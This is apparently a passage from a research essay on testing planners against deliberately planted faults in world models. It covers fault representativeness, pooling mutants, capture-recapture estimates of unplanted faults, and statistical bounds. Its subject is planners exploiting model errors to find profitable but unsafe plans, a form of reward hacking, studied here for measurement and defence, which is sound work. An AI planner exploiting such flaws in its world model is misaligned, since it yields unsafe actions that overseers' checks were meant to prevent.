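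Evidence about one use of mutants does not show whether they suit another. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) noted that several studies had compared mutants with real bugs, but very few had done so for methods that decide which tests to run first. All these studies concern tests that detect bugs. Moving from such tests to a planner that searches for profitable plans is a much bigger change than moving from one use of testing to another.

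A direct test of the prediction premise would need real errors that engineers had found and corrected in a world model. The experimenter would put each error back into a separate copy of the model, then run several planners on these copies and on ordinary mutants, with the same search effort for each planner. If the planners that most often exploited the mutants also most often exploited the real errors, the mutants would be useful for comparing planners. Estimating risk would also require the exploitation rates to be similar, because the mutants could rank the planners correctly even if every rate were double the true one.

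### Faults that would survive the checks

Many planted faults would fail checks that the real model has already passed. *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (Natella and Cotroneo, 2013) reports more than 3.8 million experiments in which a tool injected faults into three real systems. Regression tests, which developers rerun after changing a program, consistently caught up to 72% of the faults, so these faults could not represent the bugs that remain after testing. Some locations in a system also produced more representative faults than others. The paper proposes using automatic classifiers to remove the unrepresentative ones.

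Some of the real bugs that Andrews and colleagues studied in Space had been caught during testing, so mutants that are equally easy to detect may better represent the errors programmers make than the errors that remain after testing. For a model that has already passed its checks, faults that are harder to detect could be a better sample of the remaining errors. If the creators of the Siemens suite wanted to imitate remaining bugs, they were right to discard easy faults, but their cutoff of 350 tests did not correspond to any check that a real program had passed.

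The selection rule for world models is to weight planted faults by how often people make such errors and by how likely those errors are to pass every check that the real model passed. For a family of faults $k$, let $p_k$ be its share of the errors that modellers make, $s_k$ the probability that such an error survives the checks, and $e_k$ the exploitation rate on planted faults of that family that survived. The estimated exploitation rate for the remaining errors is

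$$e = \frac{\sum_k p_k s_k e_k}{\sum_k p_k s_k}.$$

The following numbers are invented.

| Family | Share of errors made | Chance of surviving | Share of remaining errors | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dynamics | 60% | 5% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Missing hazard | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Loosened bound | 10% | 90% | 37.5% | 80% |

The average exploitation rate is 32% when each error is weighted by how often modellers make it. Among the errors that remain after the checks, the average is 61%, because the checks remove most of the faults that planners seldom exploit. Correcting for the checks raises the rate here but could lower it with other numbers, so an experimenter who skips the correction could either underestimate or overestimate the rate.

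The experimenter can measure survival and exploitation, but not how often modellers make each kind of error. Ordinary software provides some evidence about which kinds survive. In *Which Software Faults Are Tests Not Detecting?*, Petrić, Hall and Bowes (2020) planted seven kinds of mutant in ten open-source Java systems, whose tests typically caught only about half of the mutants. The tests were worst at catching changed boundaries, such as "less than" in place of "less than or equal to", and removed function calls. These are the closest software equivalents of loosened bounds and missing hazards. The study used no real bugs, so it doesn't show how often programmers make either mistake.

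### Sources of realistic faults

Version histories are probably the best source of realistic faults. Just and colleagues recreated each real bug by applying its correction in reverse to the fixed program. An engineer could do the same with a world model, for example to restore the error of the missing case in the formula for following distance. Isolating one error takes work. Just and colleagues started with 1,179 apparent bug fixes. They could compile the buggy and fixed versions for 836 of them, reproduce the bug for 437 and isolate the correction for 357. A history also contains only the errors someone found. Errors people found in use are a better guide to what remains than errors the acceptance test caught.

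Comparing a simulation with measurements can reveal errors that no check of the program would find. In *Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026), a language model managed two workers in Cairo by chat as they tried to build desk lamps. Ahmed and Khalil then built a simulation in which a language model played the workers, shops and traffic, using a file of facts drawn largely from the real attempt. Technicians had missed a promised time in 3 of 5 real cases, but the file mistakenly allowed only one technician to be late, and the simulated technicians who did the wiring kept all 20 of their promises. Audits against the file could not flag the mistake because these technicians behaved as the file specified. Ahmed and Khalil found it by comparing how often things went wrong in the simulation and in reality.

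The mistake favoured plans that relied on punctual technicians. The researchers estimated that delays of 30 to 60 minutes, as in the real attempt, would have meant only about 0.04 fewer lamps per trial for agents with a page of advice. A two-hour delay on the day the workers collected the wired parts would have meant 1.2 to 2.3 fewer lamps. So the harm from leaving out a fact depends on how much slack the plan has. An experimenter could turn this mistake into a planted fault by correcting the file and then restoring the old entry in a copy.

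There can be too few measurements to reveal such gaps. Finding three late technicians out of five is consistent with a true rate of 27% to 85%, at 90% confidence. Ahmed and Khalil calculated that estimating the rate to within ten percentage points would take about 65 cases, or 13 more projects like theirs.

AI systems that build simulators are a third source, and will become more relevant if they write more of the world models. In *MarkovSim*, Lei, Chen and Zhang (2026) had an AI agent build engineering simulations in steps, with checks after each step. In 18 runs, the agent made 134 rounds of corrections. In 117 of these, the step's own checks had caught the problem. The other 17 dealt with eight faults that had passed those checks and were found only later.

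Two of the eight faults arose because the plan lacked a detail that a later step needed. In four, the agent had departed from its plan, and the check that should have caught this was too lax in that run, although the same check worked in other runs. The last two came from steps that were each correct but conflicted with each other, including a mismatch of units. A ninth fault got past every check and an AI reviewer standing in for a human engineer. The simulation gave a stress of the right size but the wrong sign, and the error was found only when the result did not match the published answer.

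These nine faults are better candidates for planting than those the steps' checks caught. An ordinary sign-reversing operator would produce the ninth. The unit mismatch needs a new operator that changes the units on one side of a connection between two parts of a model. Another example of a real error comes from the cart experiments, where language models wrote programs that left out a wall because their samples never reached it. The nine faults are too few to estimate how common each kind is, and they all come from one AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models may make different mistakes.

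A language model asked to invent realistic faults may choose ones that are milder than real errors. When Ahmed and Khalil let the model that ran their simulation choose the workers' mistakes, all nine were late reports or detours of a few minutes, which delayed the work less than typical real mistakes. The researchers then had a separate program draw the kinds of mistake at random, in the proportions they had counted in the real attempt. The same approach would suit planted faults. The experimenter would take the kinds of fault and their frequencies from real records and use the language model only to write each fault into the code.

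### Errors of kinds nobody planted

Records contain only errors that somebody noticed. The most dangerous errors in a world model may be of kinds that nobody thought to plant, since a person who overlooked a hazard when building the model will probably overlook it again when choosing faults. The software studies partly support this objection, because roughly one real bug in six had no suitable mutation operator even after researchers knew what the bug was. Ahmed and Khalil acknowledge the same gap in their simulation, where some errors concern situations that the workers never observed and none of the checks measures these errors.

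Deleting known hazards from a world model partly answers the objection that planted faults may not resemble real errors. A planner behaves the same way whether a wall is missing because an experimenter deleted it or because the modeller never knew about it. Experimenters can therefore test how a planner behaves when a hazard is missing without knowing which hazards are really missing. But modellers are more likely to know about hazards that are common or have already caused accidents. Unknown hazards may be rarer, so random tests would miss them more often, and they may lie in places where the planner behaves differently.

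Experimenters can also measure how much their results depend on knowing the kind of fault in advance. They withhold one family of faults, such as every fault that narrows an uncertainty range, from the people who design the checks. If the checks catch 90% of the faults in the familiar families but only 50% in the withheld one, and reruns with other families withheld give similar results, the 90% is a poor guide to unfamiliar kinds of error. Withholding only individual faults would not reveal this, because the designers would have seen others like them. Ahmed and Khalil used the same five random variants of their simulated city throughout development and held none back, so they warn that they may have fitted the simulator to those variants. Withholding a family is still a limited test, because somebody had to think of the faults in it.

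Independent teams can widen the range of faults, especially if some members know the physical system but did not build the model. The overlap between teams' lists also gives a rough estimate of how many kinds of error they all missed. Suppose one team lists 20 kinds and another lists 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's kinds. If it found about half of all kinds, there are about 30 in total, and neither team listed about 5 of them. This estimate is probably too low, because kinds that are hard for one team to think of are likely to be hard for the other too. The Siemens bugs show that independence is not enough, since ten people working mostly alone still produced an unrepresentative set after filtering.

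Experimenters should also limit what they claim. A mutation test can support a statement such as "this planner, with this search effort, exploited 5% of runs on missing-hazard faults that passed the acceptance test". Extending the figure to all remaining errors requires an assumption about the kinds that nobody planted. If these make up a fraction $u$ of the remaining errors, and the exploitation rate for the planted kinds is $e$, the overall rate lies between

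$$(1-u)\,e \quad\text{and}\quad (1-u)\,e + u.$$

For $e = 5\%$ and $u = 15\%$, the range is about 4% to 19%. For $u = 50\%$, it is 2.5% to 52.5%. The 15% value is close to the share of real software bugs that had no suitable operator, but that share covers only bugs that had been found, and there is no comparable figure for world models.

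## How many faults to plant, and what the counts support

An experimenter with a list of possible faults has to decide how many to plant and whether to give each one its own copy of the world model. These choices determine what resources the test needs and how much the experimenter can conclude from its counts.

### One fault per copy

When each copy holds one fault, an exploit is easy to attribute, but the planning runs add up. Testing 200 mutants at five levels of search effort, with 20 seeds at each level, takes

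$$200 \times 5 \times 20 = 20{,}000 \text{ runs}.$$

All the mutants share the reference model and one control copy, so these add only 100 runs each. At ten minutes per run, the experiment would take one computer about 140 days.

Chip designers have the same problem when they mutate a circuit and repeat its proofs. Busch's *An Efficient Methodology for Mutation-Coverage-Collection of Formal-Property-Checking* describes the procedure at the chipmaker Infineon, where tens of thousands of faults take between days and a few weeks. The standard method switches on one fault at a time, so it needs at least one run per fault. Busch's tool needs fewer runs because it builds all the faults into one circuit, each with its own switch, and lets the prover turn on any one switch from a list. If a property still holds, that single proof shows that none of the listed faults can violate it. A similar proof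 could show that an unsafe plan passes in every mutant on a list, but the planner would still have to search for such a plan.

The experimenter can also log a planner's queries once, on the reference model, and skip the run on every mutant whose altered part was never queried. Aguilar Martín's comparison of two runs with the same seed implies that the skipped runs would be identical to the run on the reference model. Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2022) explain in *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* that a shortcut of this kind doesn't work for fuzzers, because they behave randomly and may inspect the program they attack. Fixing the seed removes the randomness for a planner, but the shortcut is still ruled out if the planner or the verifier reads the model's code, as a language model might.

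### Several faults in one copy

Görz and colleagues had 141,278 mutations to test, so they put several in each copy of a program. They put two mutations in the same copy only if no known input reached both. They grouped mutations that no input had reached randomly, with up to 100 per copy. If a fuzzer crashed a copy after reaching several mutations, they split up that copy's mutations and tested them in smaller groups. Pooling reduced the number of copies to 37,146, a factor of 3.8, but evaluating one fuzzer still took about four years of processor time. The reduction ranged from a factor of 1.8 to 20. It was largest for a program in which the fuzzers reached only 427 of 17,234 mutations, and smallest for one in which they reached more than half.

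Pooling several faults in one copy of the model suits fuzzers better than planners, because a fuzzer can report many different crashes while a planner usually returns only its best plan. Suppose one fault deletes the flooding on a bridge from a delivery vehicle's map, which makes a route look 20 minutes shorter. A second fault deletes the ice on a hill road, which makes a different route look 5 minutes shorter. The planner will choose the bridge route every time, so the missing ice looks harmless, even though the planner would exploit it if it were the only fault.

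The experimenter can uncover the second fault by correcting the first and running the planner again. If 8 of 20 faults are exploitable, repeating this takes about nine planner runs, instead of 20 runs on separate copies of the model. To identify the fault a plan relied on, the experimenter can check the plan in copies that each contain one fault, which is usually much quicker than searching for a new plan. If the plan passes in none of them, it relies on a combination of faults.

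Pooling faults in one copy also makes that copy more likely to be rejected. A copy with one fault that 1% of random runs trigger passes a 40-run acceptance test 67% of the time. With ten such faults, and no run triggering more than one, it passes only 1.5% of the time. Such a copy no longer resembles a model that engineers have certified, so exploits found in it are poor evidence about certified models.

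Pairs are a compromise when only the overall rate matters. Parsai, Murgia and Demeyer (2016), in *A Model to Estimate First-Order Mutation Coverage from Higher-Order Mutation Coverage*, assume that tests kill a combined mutant exactly when they would kill at least one of its parts, and that the parts are independent. If tests kill a share $P_k$ of mutants with $k$ faults each, the estimated share for single faults is

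$$1 - (1 - P_k)^{1/k}.$$

In their illustration, tests kill 4 of 10 single mutants and 3 of the 5 pairs made from them. The 60% kill rate for pairs overstates the true 40% rate for single mutants, and the formula lowers the estimate to 37%. An experimenter could use the same formula for exploits. The planner shows only the more profitable fault of a pair, but this would not matter because the experimenter only needs to count whether the pair led to an exploit. The formula fails if the two faults interact.

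### Faults that interact

One fault can mask another. For example, an overlong stopping distance can compensate for brakes that are too strong. This seems to be rare in ordinary software. Gopinath and colleagues examined 25 projects and found that a test that catches a fault in isolation still catches it more than 99% of the time when other faults are present. That figure excludes faults so entangled that together they amount to a new one.

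They also give a theoretical reason. Suppose the first fault passes a wrong value to a second faulty function with $n$ possible outputs. If every possible function is equally likely, the second one returns the right output with probability $1/n$, which is tiny for most programs. But a verifier has only two outputs, safe and unsafe, so the formula gives one half. The assumption is crude, so one half is not a forecast, but the 99% comes from tests of ordinary programs and may not hold for safety verdicts, let alone for a planner that changes its plan whenever the model changes.

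Masking also requires the two faults to be connected. *Effectively Sampling Higher Order Mutants Using Causal Effect* (2021) argues that masking is more likely the more often one altered part of a program feeds into the other. It is therefore safer to pool faults in unrelated mechanisms.

Faults can also cause new failures when they occur together, according to *Debugging the Undebuggable* (2025), a paper on programs with several bugs. Suppose the cart's track has walls at 8 and at 10, both in front of the large reward. A mutant missing either wall still predicts that the other will stop the cart, so the planner goes left and there is no exploit. If both walls are missing from the model, the planner drives the cart straight at the first one. A modeller who never thought of walls would leave out both, so an experimenter who deletes hazards should also delete every instance of a mechanism at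 once.

Useful combinations of faults are hard to find by guessing. In *Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants*, Wong, Meinicke and colleagues (2020) looked for combinations that a test can kill only if it also kills each fault on its own. They searched five small and medium-sized programs, most of them exhaustively. One was a Monopoly game with 366 single mutants, which can form 66,795 pairs and far more larger groups. It had 818 such combinations, and only 43 of them could survive a test that killed each of their faults separately. Over 90% of the combinations found in the study contained at most four faults, usually in the same method or class. For a world model, this suggests trying small combinations within one mechanism, such as the brakes, before combining faults from different mechanisms.

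### Redundant mutants and samples

Two hundred mutants may contain far fewer than 200 different faults. In the braking example, where the car travels at 20 m/s and needs 33.3 m to stop, a mutant that assumes a deceleration of 7 m/s² approves plans that start braking as late as 28.6 m from the obstacle, and one that assumes 8 m/s² approves plans that start as late as 25 m. Every exploit of the first mutant is also an exploit of the second, and a planner that brakes as late as possible will exploit both. More mutants at 7.1 and 7.2 m/s² would raise the count but add almost no new faults.

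Petrović and colleagues explain that Google's mutation tool reports at most one mutant per line of code because evaluating all of them would take too many resources. A comparable rule for world models would be one mutant for each operator and mechanism.

After removing near-duplicates, the experimenter can test a random sample of the remaining mutants. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, explains that engineers may need the complete set to design new tests but need only a much smaller sample to estimate a rate. If planners exploit 30% of all the mutants, a sample of 50 gives a 95% margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The margin is about 6 points with 200 mutants and 3 points with 800.

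It is better to sample each family of faults separately. Suppose an automatic tool produces 5,000 changed constants and 40 deleted hazards. A single sample of 200 would contain only one or two deleted hazards on average, even though these could be the most dangerous mutants. Separate samples give a rate for each family, which the experimenter needs for the weighted estimate described earlier.

### When one test has to catch two hazards

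If a model lacks two hazards, the chance that a random test misses both is generally not the product of the chances of missing each. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the probabilities that one random run triggers each hazard, and let $r_\cup$ be the probability that it triggers at least one. All $N$ runs miss both with probability

$$(1-r_\cup)^N.$$

Multiplying the separate chances gives $(1-r_1)^N(1-r_2)^N$, which is correct only if triggering one hazard makes a run neither more nor less likely to trigger the other. Aguilar Martín proves bounds that need no such assumption:

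$$\bigl(1-\min(1,\,r_1+r_2)\bigr)^N \;\le\; (1-r_\cup)^N \;\le\; \bigl(1-\max(r_1,r_2)\bigr)^N.$$

The chance of missing both hazards equals the lower bound if no run triggers both, which is possible only when $r_1 + r_2$ is at most 1. It equals the upper bound if every run that triggers the rarer hazard also triggers the other. No tighter bounds are possible from $r_1$ and $r_2$ alone. If 1% of runs trigger each hazard, the chance that a 200-run test misses both is between 1.8% and 13.4%. Multiplying the chances of missing each hazard also gives 1.8%, which could be too low by a factor of seven.

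Aguilar Martín measured the dependence for the vehicle with two sticky patches, using 50,000 random runs for each of four layouts, and got a clear result in three of them.

| Position of near and far patch | Runs that touched both | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 6 | 0.086% | 0.190% |
| 3 and 7 | 0.044% | 0.080% |
| 4 and 6 | 0.128% | 0.062% |

In the first two layouts, a vehicle that touched one patch was less likely to touch the other, probably because a vehicle that gets stuck at the near patch has used up much of its travel. In the third, it was more likely to touch the other, because a vehicle on its way to the far patch usually passes the near one. The fourth layout, with patches at 4 and 7, showed no clear effect either way. In an earlier measurement with 600 runs per layout, at most three runs in any layout touched both patches, which was too few to measure this.

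The effect on a 40-run test is small here. The product is about 6% above the true value in the first layout and 3% below it in the third. Because the direction of the error changes with the layout, no fixed correction would work for all of them. An experimenter who plants several hazards should count the runs that trigger at least one instead of using the product.

### Estimating the faults nobody planted

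Harlan Mills of IBM proposed fault seeding for software in 1972. The method uses planted faults to estimate how many real ones remain. Ecologists use the same reasoning, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish. They mark some, put them back, and see what share of a later catch is marked.

Suppose an experimenter plants $S$ faults, and a planner exploits $s$ of them along with $n$ faults that nobody planted. If the planner is equally likely to find either kind, it has found about the same share of both. The estimated total of unplanted faults is then

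$$\hat U = \frac{nS}{s}.$$

With 8 of 20 planted faults exploited, and 3 unplanted faults also exploited, the estimated total number of unplanted faults is $3 \times 20 / 8 = 7.5$. That leaves four or five still to find.

Counting $n$ requires a more detailed simulator or trials on the real system, because the reference model also contains the unplanted faults. The planner must also get as many chances to find each unplanted fault as each planted one. If each planted fault is in its own copy of the model, the unplanted faults are in all 20 copies, so the planner gets 20 times as many chances to find them. A fair count of $n$ would come from one batch of runs on the unaltered model, the same size as the batch for each mutant.

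Even then, the estimate is imprecise. Finding 8 of 20 planted faults is consistent with a true detection rate between 19% and 64%. With 3 real faults found, that puts the total number of real faults between about 5 and 16, and the range would be wider if it allowed for chance in the count of 3.

Bias is a worse problem. If the planner finds each planted fault with probability $p$ and each of $U$ unplanted ones with probability $q$, the estimate comes out at roughly $Uq/p$. Planners look for profitable plans, so they find profitable, easily reached faults far more often than others. Engineers have probably corrected many unplanted faults of that kind after earlier planning runs exposed them. The remaining ones would then have a lower $q$, making the estimate too low. With $p = 40\%$ and $q = 10\%$, the counts in the example would correspond to 30 unplanted faults, four times the estimate.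 If the planted faults were harder to exploit than the unplanted ones, the estimate would be too high. With the same $p$ and $q = 80\%$, the counts would correspond to only about four unplanted faults.

Putting all the faults in one copy adds to the bias, because the fault that helps the planner most hides the rest. Some unplanted faults may also not help with any of the planner's tasks, in which case their $q$ is zero and they never contribute to $n$. *Fault-Based Testing* calls the assumptions behind such estimates "troubling" but still prefers the estimates to guesses, and recommends comparing estimates derived in different ways.

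An alternative that needs no planted faults is to apply the earlier estimate from two teams' overlapping lists to two planners. If they find $n_1$ and $n_2$ faults, with $m$ in common, the estimated total is $n_1 n_2/m$. This estimate can be far too low when both planners tend to find the same faults. Suppose a model has 10 profitable faults, which each planner finds with probability 90%, and 40 others, which each finds with probability 10%. On average, each planner finds 13 faults and they share 8.5, which gives an estimate of about 20 instead of 50.

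A newer approach uses ecologists' methods for estimating how many species they have not yet seen. Böhme suggested these methods for software testing, and Görz and colleagues mention them as a way to estimate the defects left in a program. The idea is that if many faults have been seen only once, many others are likely still unseen. Suppose 12 different unplanted faults are found in 1,000 independent planning runs, 4 of them once and 2 of them twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance of finding a new fault in the next run is $4/1{,}000$, or 0.4%. The Chao estimate of the number of faults still unseen is $4^2/(2 \times 2) = 4$.

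These methods allow for some faults being easier to find than others, which is why the Chao estimate is meant as a lower bound. They still cannot detect a fault that this planner would almost never exploit. Someone also has to diagnose each exploit to know whether two came from the same fault.

### What a result of no exploits supports

Suppose a planner finds no exploit in any of 60 mutants, drawn independently from a population of faults. If it could exploit a share $p$ of that population, a result this clean would have probability $(1-p)^{60}$. This falls to 5% when

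$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\%.$$

With no exploits among 60 mutants, we can be 95% confident that the planner exploits at most about 5% of such faults. When there are no exploits, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of mutants. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 mutants without an exploit. A single exploit among the 60 would raise it to 7.7%.

The limit applies only to that fault population, planner and search effort, on tasks like those in the test. The cross-entropy method lost no return on the cart without a wall, but random shooting drove into the wall in every episode, so a clean result for the first planner would have been badly misleading about the second. Mutants that no planner could exploit also make the result look stronger than it is. If 20 of the 60 mutants had only conservative faults, the limit for the permissive ones would be 7.2%.

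Repeated runs on one mutant cannot replace more mutants. Sixty clean runs on a copy with one deleted wall are good evidence about that wall but very little about other faults. Aguilar Martín avoided this mistake when reporting that language models had failed to recover the rule for a patch in all 156 attempts. Those attempts used only 20 independent sets of random runs. Treating all 156 as independent would have put the upper limit on the success rate at 2.3%. Counting the 20 sets instead gave an upper limit of 16.8% on the chance that at least one attempt on a new set would succeed.

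A formula from survey statistics shows how much repetition is worth. If two runs on the same mutant have correlation $\rho$, then $k$ runs on each of $m$ mutants give as precise an estimate of the average exploitation rate as

$$\frac{mk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

runs on separate mutants. At one level of search effort, the experiment with 200 mutants and 20 seeds makes 4,000 runs. The table compares it with other ways of dividing them.

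| Mutants | Seeds per mutant | Equivalent runs if ρ = 0.3 | Equivalent runs if ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 597 | 221 |
| 800 | 5 | 1,818 | 870 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

The cart's results suggest a high correlation, because random shooting hit the wall in all 20 episodes at every position. With $\rho = 0.9$, 20 seeds per mutant give little more information than one. Using 800 mutants with five seeds each would give almost four times as much information for the same number of runs, provided the experimenter can find 800 distinct faults. If the experimenter can find only 60, extra seeds can give a more precise estimate of how often the planner exploits each one, but they will barely change the 5% limit for the wider population.
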